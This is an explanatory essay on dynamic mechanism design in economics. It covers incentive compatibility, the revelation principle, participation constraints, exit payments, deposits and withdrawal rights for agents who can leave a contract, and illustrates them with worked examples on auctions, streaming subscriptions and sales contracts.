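# Designing dynamic mechanisms for several agents who choose when to take part

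## Private information, payments and the right to leave

In economic theory, mechanism design studies how to choose the rules of an interaction when the participants know things that the rule-maker does not. Economists call the rule-maker the principal and the participants the agents. The principal might be a seller choosing an auction format, a regulator setting terms for a monopoly, or a firm assigning work to contractors. Dynamic mechanism design covers relationships that last for several rounds, during which the agents keep learning. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), uses gym memberships and mobile phone contracts as leading examples. A customer knows what the service is worth to him now but is unsure what it will be worth next year, and the provider has to write a contract that suits customers who differ in both respects. Many of these customers can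 also cancel. When agents depend on one another, one agent's departure can change what the arrangement is worth to the rest.

### Honesty, obedience and consent

An agent's *state* in a round (also called his "type") is the private information he has that affects his payoff. A bidder's state is the value he puts on the object; a contractor's might be his cost of doing the job this week. The principal influences him through *transfers*, payments to or from him that depend on what he reports or does. Most of this literature assumes quasilinear payoffs, meaning an agent's payoff is the value he gets from the outcome minus the money he pays.

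In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses "adverse selection" for the difficulty of getting people to share private information honestly, and "moral hazard" for the difficulty of getting them to follow a plan when others cannot monitor their efforts. When a contractor delivers half a batch, the principal faces adverse selection if she can count the items but cannot tell whether his costs have risen, and moral hazard if she cannot see how hard he worked. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *A Dynamic Adverse Selection Multiagent Model with Off-Menu Actions*, study several agents who may leave in any round. They assume only adverse selection, with a principal who observes the agents' actions but not their states.

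A set of rules is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by behaving as the principal intends, given that the others do. Plausible rules often fail this test. In an example from Myerson's lecture, an object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its seller and either 100 or 20 to a buyer, with even odds in each case. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever a trade would benefit both, sets the price halfway between. A seller whose value is 0 expects 30 from honesty, because he sells at 50 to a buyer who values the object at 100 and at 10 to one who values it at 20. If he claims a value of 80, he sells only to the first kind of buyer, at 90, and expects 45, so he does better by lying. The mediator can make honesty the best choice only by letting some worthwhile trades fail. In the best plan that treats the two sides alike, trades with a total gain of only 20 dollars go through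 with probability 5/6, so a worthwhile sale is lost in one meeting out of twelve.

That plan also has to respect a *participation constraint*, which requires that taking part be worth at least as much as the outside option at a stated moment. Here it caps the eager party's margin at 20 dollars, since a buyer with a value of 20 will not pay more. The constraint can reduce efficiency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that funds public goods with full efficiency. Some people would rather stay out once they know their own state, so the scheme works only where participation is compulsory. Mailath and Postlewaite later showed that when participation is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the probability of funding a project tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

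The principal could use rules with any number of messages and stages, but the *revelation principle* narrows the search. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcome, in which each agent simply reports his state and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose that in the original equilibrium an agent in state s sends the message m(s). In the direct mechanism, he reports a state and the principal does whatever the old rules prescribed for the corresponding message. If he could gain by reporting t instead of s, he could already have gained by sending m(t) instead of m(s), so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, writes that such a bidder could have gained by "lying to himself".

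The principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists. Novikov (2026) points out in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that this equilibrium may not be the only one, so a designer who relies on the principle also relies on the agents to settle on the intended behaviour.

In Zhang and Zhu's version, agents choose actions instead of reporting their states. The principal publishes a *task rule*, which gives the action she wants from an agent in each state, and the agent picks an action from the resulting menu. Picking the action meant for state s has the same effect as reporting s. The equivalent of honesty is *obedience*, which means taking the action the task rule assigns to one's true state.

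### One buyer, one price

The smallest useful case has one seller, who has no use for the object herself, and one buyer whose value v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price p he buys with probability 1 − p, so the seller expects p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, work out how the gains divide:

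| | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.25 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.125 |
| Value of trades that do not happen | 0.125 |
| Total value if the object always changed hands | 0.5 |

A seller who could see v would charge exactly v and collect the full 0.5 on average. Because she cannot, a buyer with a value of 0.8 keeps 0.3. The gain an agent keeps because the principal cannot see his state is called his *information rent*. The seller limits this rent by refusing to sell below 0.5, but she then loses trade with buyers who have lower values. Revenue-maximising contracts often involve a similar trade-off between rent and efficiency.

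The rent follows a formula that holds for every incentive-compatible mechanism. Let Q(v) be the probability that a buyer who reports v receives the object, and U(v) his expected payoff when he is honest. A buyer with value v can always pretend to have value s. He would then get what the s-buyer gets, plus the difference in value whenever he receives the object, so honesty requires

U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)·Q(s).

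The same inequality holds with v and s exchanged. Together they trap the change in U between (v − s)·Q(s) and (v − s)·Q(v). Two things follow: Q cannot fall as the value rises, and, as s approaches v, the slope of U at v must be Q(v). Adding up the slopes gives the static *envelope formula*:

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(x) dx.

Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, shows that for general actions the slope of the agent's payoff equals the rate at which his value for his assigned action rises with his state, holding the action constant.

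Once the seller has chosen who gets the object and what the lowest-value buyer earns, she has also determined what every buyer pays on average. The formula also shows why she cannot improve on the posted price. Selling to a buyer with value x creates value x, but raising Q at x also adds to the rent of every buyer whose value is above x, and the share of such buyers is 1 − x. Her net gain from selling to the x-buyer is therefore x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which is positive only when x is above 0.5. So she should sell to everyone above 0.5 and nobody below, which a price of 0.5 achieves. Economists call 2x − 1 the virtual value, and Myerson's optimal auctions rank bidders by it.

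### When states change from round to round

If the buyer returns in a second round with a new value that only he learns, his behaviour in the first round can affect the terms he is offered in the second. A phone customer who expects to make many calls may choose the plan for light users, even though it suits him poorly this month, if light users get better offers later. In Yoon's two-period model, a separate condition for each period rules this out. Honest reporting in the second period must be best for the agent whatever he reported in the first, and honest reporting in the first must be best for him when he takes both periods into account.

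The agent's true first state also affects both his payoff now and the odds on his later states. A customer with a high value today probably expects his value to be high next month, and that knowledge earns him rent too. The size of this rent depends on the *impulse response*, the amount by which a small change in today's state changes a later one. The dynamic envelope formula adds a term containing the impulse response for each later round.

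The principal can also benefit when agents learn their information over time. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, observe that an agent who must report each piece of information before he learns the next has fewer ways to lie than one who knows everything at the start. In the uniform example, suppose the buyer signs before he learns v. He expects the object to be worth 0.5, so the seller can charge him 0.5 at signing for the right to take the object free. She collects 0.5 instead of an average of 0.25, every trade takes place, and the buyer's expected rent is zero. Most real customers know something, but not everything, about their future when they sign. For revenue-maximising contracts, Bergemann and Välimäki's survey traces the rent to what the agent knows when he signs. For many random processes this early knowledge tells him little about distant rounds, so the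 seller has less and less reason to distort trade as the relationship goes on.

All this assumes that the principal commits to the whole contract at the start. Without that commitment, she would be tempted to exploit what the agent revealed in earlier rounds.

### When agents can leave

The contract signed in advance works only if the buyer cannot leave it. If he pays nothing until he has seen v and can then leave without paying, the seller faces the static problem again and earns 0.25. Revenue therefore depends on when an agent can refuse as well as on the price, and a contract that satisfies a participation constraint at signing may violate it a round later.

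When the constraint is checked in every round, the model must also specify what the agent compares with leaving. An agent who thinks ahead can stay for this round and decide again in the next, but many models compare leaving now only with staying to the end. Suppose a contractor has two rounds left and an outside option worth zero. This round costs him 1. The next will bring him either a gain of 4 or a loss of 4, with even odds, and he will learn which before it starts. Staying to the end is worth −1 on average, so by the usual comparison he quits. But if he stays now and leaves only on bad news, he expects −1 + ½·4 = 1, so he stays. This expected payoff of 1 is his *staying value*, which is what he expects from now on if he stays this round and then acts as well as he can, including by leaving later.

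If staying to the end beats leaving in every state of every round, the option to quit later has no value and the two comparisons agree. They differ when some agents are expected to leave, which the principal may well want. For example, a firm can be better off without a contractor whose costs have risen permanently. Zhang and Zhu therefore give the principal an *exit payment*, a sum that an agent receives on leaving, or pays if it is negative. She can set it so that agents leave in the states where she wants them to and stay in the others. The right to leave also lets agents cheat in new ways, such as choosing the wrong action today and leaving before the later round in which they would bear its cost.

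Each of these decisions is harder with several agents. An agent deciding whether to leave must form a *conjecture* about when the others will leave, because their departure can change his payoff, and they must form one about him. What he learns about them along the way also matters, as Myerson's trading example shows. The plan that restores honesty in that example works because the two traders report separately. If a seller with a value of 0 first heard that the buyer had admitted to a value of 100, he would earn 50 by being honest and 5/6 of 80, or about 67, by claiming a value of 80. Agents also learn about each other when they see someone leave.

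The models also need an assumption about how the agents' states are related. Myerson's auction paper has two bidders whose values are 10 or 100 and tend to coincide. The seller attaches a side bet to a low report, under which the bidder pays 30 if his rival's value turns out to be 100 and receives 15 if it is 10. A low bidder who reports honestly breaks even on the bet on average. A high bidder who pretends to be low loses 15 on average, because his rival is probably high as well, and this loss cancels what he would gain by buying at a low price. The seller collects the entire value of the object, 70 on average, and the bidders keep no rent. To exclude such schemes, Pavan and colleagues assume that each agent's information is independent of the others', conditional on what he himself has received. The scheme also requires that bidders cannot leave, because a low bidder who has just learned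 that he owes 30 and gets nothing would leave if he could.

### The line of work

Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and several economists independently found the revelation principle in the years that followed. According to Novikov, Burkov had formulated a closely related idea, the fair play principle, in the Soviet Union by 1969. Under this principle, the planner gives each agent the plan that is best for him according to his own report. Myerson's 1981 paper solved the static auction problem.

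Baron and Besanko extended the method to two periods in 1984 to study the regulation of a monopoly. Courty and Li used a similar model in 2000 for tickets sold in advance, an example of sequential screening, which means selling in stages to a buyer who is still learning his value. Eső and Szentes extended the analysis to several agents in 2007. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) studied a planner who maximises total benefit rather than revenue, and found payments that give every agent a reason to report truthfully and stay after every history. Pavan and colleagues unified the work on maximising revenue in 2014 with a general envelope formula for many rounds and many agents.

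Pavan and colleagues require only at the start that agents be willing to take part. The first step of their method imposes this requirement only on agents with the lowest initial states, and the others then take part willingly if the lowest initial state is also the worst one to be in. Bergemann and Välimäki's pivot paper lets an agent opt out for good after any history, and compares his payoff under the mechanism with what he would get if the planner went on without him. Zhang and Zhu class this paper and most other work on participation over time as myopic, because the agent who decides whether to stay plans his future reports but assumes that he will not quit later. In their own model, agents plan their exits along with their actions, over a finite number of rounds.

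## Writing down the game: states, actions, timing and exit

Zhang and Zhu begin with a game that has no principal. It has finitely many agents and T rounds. In each round t, an agent has a private state sₜ and takes an action, each a number in a closed interval. Their two examples are insurance against cyber attacks and a streaming service. In the streaming example, the agents are subscribers and each round is a month. A subscriber's state is the value he expects from the service that month, and his action is the plan he uses. The firm can see his plan but not how much he expects to value the service.

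States change according to the equation

sₜ₊₁ = κ(sₜ, hₜ₊₁, ωₜ₊₁).

Here hₜ₊₁ is the public history, which lists every agent's actions up to and including round t, and ωₜ₊₁ is a random shock that affects this agent alone. A heavy viewer may become a moderate one because he has less free time (a shock) or because past programmes disappointed him (an effect of the history). Since the history contains everyone's actions, one agent's choice today can shift another agent's state tomorrow. Zhang and Zhu assume that the next state can fall anywhere in its interval, whatever the current state is. The firm therefore cannot rule out that a subscriber who has watched little for years will be a heavy viewer next month.

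An agent's reward in a round is u(sₜ, aₜ), where aₜ lists all agents' actions. This function does not include other agents' states, so what they know affects his reward only through what they do.

### What the principal adds

The principal intervenes by publishing a mechanism, ⟨σ, ρ, φ⟩, which has three parts for each agent in each round.

| Symbol | Name | Depends on | In the streaming service |
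|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Task rule | The agent's state and the history | The plan the firm intends for each kind of viewer |
| ρ | Transfer | All agents' actions this round and the history | The monthly charge (a negative ρ) |
| φ | Exit payment | The history only | A parting credit, or a cancellation fee if negative |

An agent who stays for a round receives u + ρ. An agent who leaves receives φ instead, and nothing afterwards. Events unfold in this order:

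1. Before round 1, the principal publishes ⟨σ, ρ, φ⟩ for every round and gives up the right to change it.
2. At the start of round t, everyone knows the history hₜ and who is still taking part. The task rule turns the history into a menu of actions for each agent.
3. Each agent learns his state.
4. Each agent decides whether to stay or leave.
5. Those who stay choose an action from their menus.
6. The principal pays ρ to each agent who stayed and φ to each agent who left.
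7. The round's states, actions and departures become public, and new shocks produce the next states.

An agent who stays chooses his action without knowing who has just left, because departures become public only at the end of the round. His conjecture about the others must therefore cover the current round as well as later ones.

When an agent is deciding whether to stay, let G(L) be the total he expects if round L is his last, counting his rewards and transfers from now through round L and the exit payment in round L + 1. If L is the game's final round, there is no exit payment. Zhang and Zhu define the staying value as the largest G(L), and the on-rent as that value minus the exit payment available now.

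Taken literally, this formula has the agent fix his last round today, which ignores the benefit of waiting for news. The contractor who loses 1 this round and will then gain or lose 4 expects −1 from either fixed plan, but 1 if he stays now and decides after the news. A formula that includes this possibility works one round at a time. If Wₜ is the staying value in round t, then

Wₜ = E[uₜ + ρₜ + max(φₜ₊₁, Wₜ₊₁)],

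where the last term lets him choose the better of leaving and staying after he has seen his next state. Zhang and Zhu treat the two forms as the same, but where an agent may later prefer to leave, the round-by-round form is the correct one for an agent who can react to what he learns.

### Why the exit payment depends only on the past

An agent who leaves has not yet acted in the current round, so the principal cannot base his payment on a current action. She cannot base it on his state either, because she does not see it, and if she asked him to report it, he would name whichever state paid him most. After a given history, she must therefore pay him the same amount in every state in which he leaves.

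The designer could base the exit payment on what the other agents do in the same round, since she pays only after they have acted. Zhang and Zhu exclude this, so the agent knows the posted payment before he decides whether to leave.

*On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) studies an earlier model with a single agent, who reports his state and decides whether to stop at the same moment. For the round in which he stops, the contract includes one payment that depends on his report and another, the posted price, that depends only on the date. The principal can use the posted price as an early-termination fee or as a reward for leaving when she wants him to. In the model with several agents, an agent makes no report as he leaves, so only the posted price remains, but it can depend on everything the agents have done so far. An agent must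 therefore consider how his action today will affect the terms on which he can leave later.

If the principal posts one exit payment for each history, it has limited control over who leaves. The payment does not vary with the agent's current state. The agent leaves in any state where the value of staying is less than the payment, so the exit region may consist of several separate intervals.

In the streaming example, heavy viewers may cost the firm more in licence fees, bandwidth and customer service than they pay, and Zhang and Zhu note that the firm may then prefer them to cancel. Suppose it is the last month of the contract, states lie between 0 and 1, a plan that opens up a share a of the catalogue is worth s·a to a viewer in state s, and viewers who leave get only the exit payment. A heavy viewer can always pick the plan meant for a lighter one and get at least as much out of it, so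 staying is worth at least as much to the heavy viewer. Any exit payment that persuades heavy viewers to leave will therefore persuade lighter ones too, so the firm cannot buy out its heavy viewers alone.

The result changes if heavy viewers have a better alternative. Suppose the firm offers a single plan with half the catalogue for 0.1, and a rival sells a full catalogue for 0.6. The rival's offer is worth s − 0.6 to viewers with s above 0.6 and nothing to the others. Compared with that alternative, staying is worth 0.5s − 0.1 to viewers up to 0.6 and 0.5 − 0.5s to those above. This value rises to 0.2 at s = 0.6 and falls to zero at s = 1. In the notation, σ(s) = 0.5 for every s and ρ = −0.1. If the firm sets φ = 0.1, viewers below 0.4 and above 0.8 leave. The firm loses its heaviest viewers, but it also pays its lightest ones to leave. If it instead charges a cancellation fee of slightly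 more than 0.1, everyone stays, including the viewers it wanted to lose.

### Why the principal can limit herself to obedient mechanisms

Zhang and Zhu prove a dynamic version of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which obedience is an equilibrium and the principal does equally well.

The proof follows the static one, except that it rewrites the task rule. If viewers in state 0.3 have been choosing the plan that the firm meant for state 0.5, the new task rule assigns that plan to state 0.3. Transfers and exit payments don't change. Agents who follow the new rule take the same actions as before, so the history, payments and departures are the same, and each agent's conjecture about the others is still correct. The new menu contains only plans that some viewers were already choosing, so agents gain no new deviations.

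"Equilibrium" here means a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Each agent's decision must be best for him after every history, given his beliefs, and he must update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The principal's problem is then to

maximise Q over ⟨σ, ρ, φ⟩, subject to obedience being a perfect Bayesian equilibrium,

where Q is her objective, such as the agents' total payoff or her own revenue. This is an optimisation problem with an equilibrium inside its constraint. To evaluate a candidate mechanism, she has to work out how the agents would play it, including when they would leave. The pattern of exits is not something she chooses directly. It results from the three rules, and she can only choose them so that it matches the pattern she wants. Obedience must also withstand combined deviations, in which an agent takes the wrong action and then leaves.

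The problem assumes that the principal receives the payoff from the obedient equilibrium, although the same mechanism may have other equilibria. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the principal assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. The same is true within the class of environments where agents' states are independent and each agent cares only about his own. Agents move simultaneously in his games, so the theorem does not apply directly to a game with many rounds. But multiple equilibria are at least as serious a concern there, because an agent who expects others to leave may leave too.

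### What the simplifying assumptions cost

In this model, each agent decides every round whether to take part, but an agent who leaves cannot come back. If the contractor could sit out the losing round and return only on good news, his expected payoff would be 2 instead of 1, and the principal would lose a round of work. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) likewise describes a repeated mechanism in which an agent who refuses once gets his outside option from then on. A principal who can commit may therefore make exit final to discourage temporary absences. A streaming firm would find this hard to do, because it would have to turn away former subscribers who were willing to pay.

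When exit is final, agents also have a reason to wait. *Strategic Network Abandonment* (2025) studies members of a network who can leave for good while their outside opportunities slowly improve. A member who is still better off inside loses nothing by staying another round, because he can leave later. In Zhang and Zhu's model, states can rise as well as fall, so an agent may stay even while he is losing money.

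The model also assumes that agents' states are independent in each round, which excludes common shocks, such as a popular series ending and making many subscribers value the service less in the same month. The assumption prevents the principal from using one agent's behaviour to check another's, as the seller does with side bets in Myerson's auction example. It also simplifies agents' conjectures about who will leave, because a heavy viewer and a light viewer who have seen the same history expect the same departures. With common shocks, a viewer who had lost interest would expect others to have lost interest too.

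Models with a weaker right to leave also usually assume that agents' states are independent. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) does so for several agents, but lets them refuse only once, after they learn their first state. The designer's choices do not affect how states change in that framework, but they can in Zhang and Zhu's, because past actions enter the state equation.

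A more questionable assumption is that everyone learns the true states after each round. Agents then don't have to infer what the others knew, because their beliefs about the others' present states follow from the state equation. Zhang and Zhu also argue that obedient agents reveal their states by their actions. This holds only if the task rule gives each state its own action. In the example with a single plan, viewers who stay all do the same thing, so their actions reveal only that they stayed.

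If the principal saw the true states one round late, she could fine any agent whose last action did not match his state. The model rules out such fines because ρ and φ depend on past actions, not past states. A streaming firm never learns what a month of viewing was worth to a customer, so in this application the limit on payments is realistic but the disclosure of states is not.

Finally, agents decide whether to leave after learning their state but before acting, which economists call the *interim* stage. Zhang and Zhu sketch an alternative in which the agent acts first and decides afterwards, and they call it *ex post* participation. (Elsewhere "ex post" often refers to a guarantee that agents will not regret taking part once they know more.) Two things change:

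- The exit payment can now depend on the action the agent has just taken.
- The agent must decide whether to go on before he learns his next state.

The second change can hurt the contractor, because he would have to decide at the end of this round whether to work the next one without knowing whether it will bring a gain or a loss of 4. Continuing would be worth zero on average, so taking part in this round would be worth −1 instead of 1. The principal is better informed, because she can infer an obedient agent's current state from his action if each state has a different action. Zhang and Zhu expect this to make exit payments easier to design, but they leave the full analysis to others.

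### If the principal can commit only for one round

All of this assumes that the principal can commit to her rules until the end. An example with one customer shows what that commitment is worth. A firm rents out the same item in two successive months. The customer values it at either 3 or 1 a month, with equal probability, and this value does not change. A firm that can commit charges 3 in both months, rents only if the customer's value is 3, and expects total revenue of 3.

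A firm that can commit only for the current month cannot do this. If a customer with a value of 3 were sure to rent at once, the firm would conclude from a refusal that his value was 1 and would cut the price to 1 in the second month. He would then gain 2 by waiting and nothing by renting in both months at 3, so he waits. The firm does better by limiting what it learns in the first month, and the most it can earn is 2.5. One way to earn this is to charge 1 in the first month, so that both kinds of customer rent and the firm learns nothing about their values. It can then still profitably charge 3 in the second month, for an expected total of 1 + 1.5.

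This undermines the ordinary revelation principle, because if the customer honestly reports a value of 3 in the first month, the firm will use the report against him in the second. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) solves this by separating what the agent tells the mechanism from what the principal learns. The agent reports his state privately, as he might to a trusted intermediary. The mechanism then produces a public outcome for the round, such as a sale, and a public message to the principal.

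Doval and Skreta prove that the principal loses nothing by using a simple class of such mechanisms, in which the message is a belief, a probability for each possible state. In each round the agent takes part and reports honestly, and the belief in the message is the one a rational observer would hold after seeing it. The agent's report affects the outcome only through the message. In the rental example, the intermediary arranges a first-month rental at a price of 1 and announces that the odds are still even.

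The principal now faces two constraints besides participation and honesty. Her possible beliefs next month, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to what she believed beforehand. For each of those beliefs, the planned mechanism must also be the one she would then choose. This second requirement, which Doval and Skreta call *sequential rationality* of the designer, rules out charging 3 in both months.

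The restriction can also change which kind of contract is best. With commitment, a posted price is the best way to sell to a single buyer in the static problem. Doval and Skreta find that a seller without commitment who has two periods to sell a durable good can sometimes earn strictly more by rationing, so that a buyer who is willing to pay does not always get the good. Doval and Skreta (2019) extend the method to a seller with no final period in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*. They use their version of the revelation principle to simplify the problem, find the binding constraints, maximise the virtual surplus, and then check that the solution satisfies the constraints they had set aside.

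Doval and Skreta's main theorem assumes that the agent's state never changes, but a second theorem allows it to change from round to round in a way that may depend on the current state and outcome. Payoffs must be separate for each round. This setting is close to Zhang and Zhu's, except that it has a single agent. The theorems therefore do not cover a principal who bargains round by round with several agents who can see one another leave.

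They also assume that the principal obeys the rules of the current round. Novikov describes work by Akbarpour and Li that drops this assumption. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the organiser cannot gain by breaking its rules in ways the bidders would not detect. They prove that if an optimal auction is static and makes honest bidding best whatever the others do, it cannot be credible. The principal in Zhang and Zhu's model would face a similar temptation if agents had to rely on it to report the others' actions, since transfers can depend on everyone's actions.

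Exit payments also depend heavily on the principal's commitment. Suppose an agent stays today because he has been promised a bonus for leaving next month. When the time comes, the principal would rather not pay it. If she could reset φ each month, he would have to value staying by the exit terms he expects her to offer later, whatever she announced at the start.

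## Choosing the participation guarantee and counting its cost

A principal who lets agents leave must decide how much to promise those who take part. She might promise only that the contract is worth signing on average, or that nobody will ever end up worse off for joining. Stronger promises leave her fewer payment schemes to choose from, and in the simplest sale the strongest promise halves her revenue.

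### Five guarantees

Let uₜ be an agent's payoff in round t, including transfers, and let Uₜ be the sum of his payoffs from round t to the end, so that U₁ is his payoff from the whole contract. Eₜ stands for his expectation once he has learned his state in round t, and E₀ for his expectation before he knows anything. If his outside option is worth zero, the usual guarantees are these:

| Guarantee | Condition, whatever states arise | Plain reading |
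|---|---|---|
| Before any information | E₀[U₁] ≥ 0 | Signing pays on average |
| After the first state | E₁[U₁] ≥ 0 | Signing pays for every kind of agent |
| Every round, looking forward | Eₜ[Uₜ] ≥ 0 for every t | Staying always pays from now on |
| Realised total | U₁ ≥ 0 | Nobody ends with a loss |
| Every round's payoff | uₜ ≥ 0 for every t | Nobody loses in any round |

Zhang and Zhu call the last of these limited liability. Models of labour contracts often use that name for a weaker rule, under which the agent never pays the principal. Paying a contractor 5 for a job that costs them 10 satisfies the weaker rule but not the guarantee in the table.

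A contract that satisfies the bottom row satisfies every other row, and among the first three conditions, each implies the one above it. But the ranking is not complete. An agent who paid a large fee in round 1 may gain from every later round and still finish with a loss. An agent who gains 10 in round 1 and faces a certain loss of 1 in round 2 has a positive total, but he will leave after round 1.

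The principal can often fix the second problem by changing when she takes payment. Suppose she charges a buyer the full value he reports in each round and settles the difference in the last one. His total gain for any sequence of reports is the same as before, so he has the same incentive to report honestly. He now breaks even in every round until the last, when he receives his entire gain. If that total is never negative, this schedule meets the strictest guarantee. *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts* (2016) also relies on moving payments to earlier stages.

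When agents can collect an exit payment φₜ, the forward-looking condition requires the value of staying to be at least φₜ. With several agents, the designer must also decide how much each agent may know about the others when he chooses whether to stay. Bergemann and Välimäki's pivot mechanism satisfies the forward-looking condition even for an agent who knows everyone's current state.

### One sale under each guarantee

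In the uniform example, the buyer pays 0.5 at signing, before he learns his value v, and then gets the good free.

The buyer breaks even on average, so the contract meets the guarantee before any information. He has no private information when he signs, so it also meets the guarantee after the first state. Once he has paid the fee, he gets the good at no further charge, and its value v is never negative, so the contract meets the forward-looking guarantee too. The seller earns 0.5 under all three guarantees, so the forward-looking one costs her nothing.

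The buyer ends with a loss whenever v is below 0.5, which happens half the time. If he may never end with a loss, the seller faces the static problem again and earns 0.25 from a price of 0.5. Because the buyer pays on delivery, this price also satisfies the guarantee on every round's payoff. The seller therefore loses revenue only in moving from the forward-looking guarantee to the guarantee on the realised total.

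*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) describes the same choice for any distribution of values, using the example of an executive who may need a flight next week. The airline can charge him the average value today, or wait and charge the price p that maximises p times the chance that his value exceeds p.

### Deposits

A deposit lets the principal satisfy the forward-looking guarantee when the contract alone would not. Suppose that in some later states an agent would expect to lose up to D by staying. The principal collects D at signing and returns it at the end to agents who stayed. For an agent who stays, the deposit cancels out whatever he reports, so it changes neither the value of signing nor his reasons for honesty. But in a later round he loses D if he leaves, and the condition for staying becomes

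Eₜ[Uₜ] + D ≥ 0,

which now always holds.

Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, gives an example. A worker's cost for a day's work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and he learns it that morning. The firm takes a $100 deposit the day before, pays $5 for the day, and returns the deposit if he works. He breaks even on average, so he signs the contract. If his cost turns out to be $10, he still works, because he would otherwise lose $100. The firm is certain to get the work and pays only the worker's average cost.

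This is why, in models of dynamic contracts, it is often enough to check participation at the start. Charging an agent D to leave has the same effect as the deposit, so a principal who can set D as high as she likes needs to consider exit only if she wants some agents to leave. Bergemann and Välimäki make the related point that, with quasilinear payoffs, only the agent's private information stops the principal from selling him the project at the outset. A deposit cannot help with the guarantee on the realised total, though, because the worker with a cost of $10 is still $5 worse off after getting his $100 back.

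In practice, principals often cannot take large deposits. Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, collect several reasons:

- California bars employers from demanding cash bonds from employees or applicants, and German law prohibits employment bonds too, with exceptions such as bonds for costly training.
- Procurement contracts commonly include performance bonds, which the supplier gets back on completion, but suppliers short of cash can post only small ones.
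- Courts in the United States and Germany can strike down or reduce penalties that are out of proportion.
- The Dodd-Frank Act limits the penalties American lenders can charge borrowers who repay a mortgage early.

The uniform example shows how much a limited deposit is worth. Let B be the most the seller can keep if the buyer walks away. The seller chooses a fee of at most B and a price on delivery such that the buyer is willing to sign.

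| Largest fee B | Price on delivery | Seller's revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.457 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When B is at most 0.125, the seller adds the fee to the old price, which transfers the buyer's gain to her without changing the amount of trade. Above 0.125, she has to cut the price to keep him willing to sign, and the lower price leads to additional sales. Krähmer and Strausz prove more generally that the ordinary posted price remains optimal below a first threshold for B, and that the buyer's right to walk away no longer matters above a second. In this example, the thresholds are 0.125 and 0.5.

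### Withdrawal rights

A European directive adopted in 2011 gives people who buy online or by mail order two weeks to withdraw and obliges the seller to refund everything they have paid, which reduces B to zero. Krähmer and Strausz study the effect on a buyer who knows only which of several groups he belongs to when he signs. Each group has its own distribution of values, and he learns his exact value once he has the good.

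When buyers have no withdrawal right, the seller offers a menu of contracts, each combining an up-front fee with a price for keeping the good. Optimistic buyers choose a high fee and a low price, while doubtful buyers choose a lower fee and a higher price. The menu therefore sorts buyers before they learn their values.

If buyers have the right to withdraw, the fee cannot be positive, because a buyer whose value equals the price gains nothing from keeping the good and would lose the fee. The seller could still offer a menu that pays buyers to accept higher prices, but she would not gain from doing so. Suppose she instead offered only the contract on that menu with the lowest price that covers her cost, and set its fee to zero. This would produce more worthwhile sales than the contracts with higher prices, and the buyers who chose those contracts would be no better off, since they could already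 have chosen this one. She would therefore earn at least as much, so the best contract is a single posted price, the same one a shop would charge customers who can inspect the good first. With several buyers, the same reasoning leads to Myerson's static auction.

This argument covers contracts under which a buyer either gets the good or does not. If the seller can also sell a chance of getting it, Krähmer and Strausz need the ratio (1 − Gᵢ(v))/gⱼ(v) to fall as v rises for every pair of groups i and j. Here Gᵢ(v) is the share of group i with values below v, and gⱼ(v) is the density of values in group j.

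A lottery can be profitable when this condition fails. Suppose 60 per cent of buyers will value the good at 3, 2 or 0 with equal odds, and the rest always value it at 1. The best single price, either 1 or 2, earns 0.8 per buyer. Now let each buyer choose at signing between two contracts:

- the right to buy later at a price of 2;
- a one-in-three chance of being offered the good at a price of 1.

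Buyers with uncertain values expect to gain 1/3 from either contract, so they are willing to take the first. The steady buyers take the second. Revenue rises to about 0.93, and no buyer pays more than the good is worth to him.

Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, establish necessary and sufficient conditions for a posted price to be optimal. When it is not, the seller offers a menu of quantities that sorts buyers by what they know at signing, where a one-in-three chance of getting the good is equivalent to a third of it. They solve the case of two groups completely. Heumann (2020), in the *Supplement to "Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint"*, also constructs a two-stage learning process in which the seller earns more than she would from any static contract. Krähmer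 and Strausz's result therefore holds only for certain distributions, and a designer has to check whether hers is one of them before she gives up on sorting.

Withdrawal rights never help the seller, but they can raise or lower total gains. In the uniform example, where buyers know nothing at signing, the rights cut total gains from 0.5 to 0.375. They can raise total gains if some buyers are nearly sure to want the good. Suppose the good costs 0.25 to make. Half the buyers are doubtful, with uniform values, and the other half are keen, with values distributed like the highest of 21 uniform draws. Without withdrawal rights, the seller charges doubtful buyers about 0.94, to stop keen buyers from choosing the doubtful buyers' contract. With the rights, she charges everyone about 0.85, so more doubtful buyers keep the good and total gains rise from about 0.375 to 0.393. Krähmer and Strausz point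 out that in other cases even the buyers can lose, because the seller responds with prices that prevent more sales.

### Future dealings in place of a deposit

A seller who has to refund the buyer's fee has no leverage over him in a single sale, but with repeated sales she can use the terms of later rounds.

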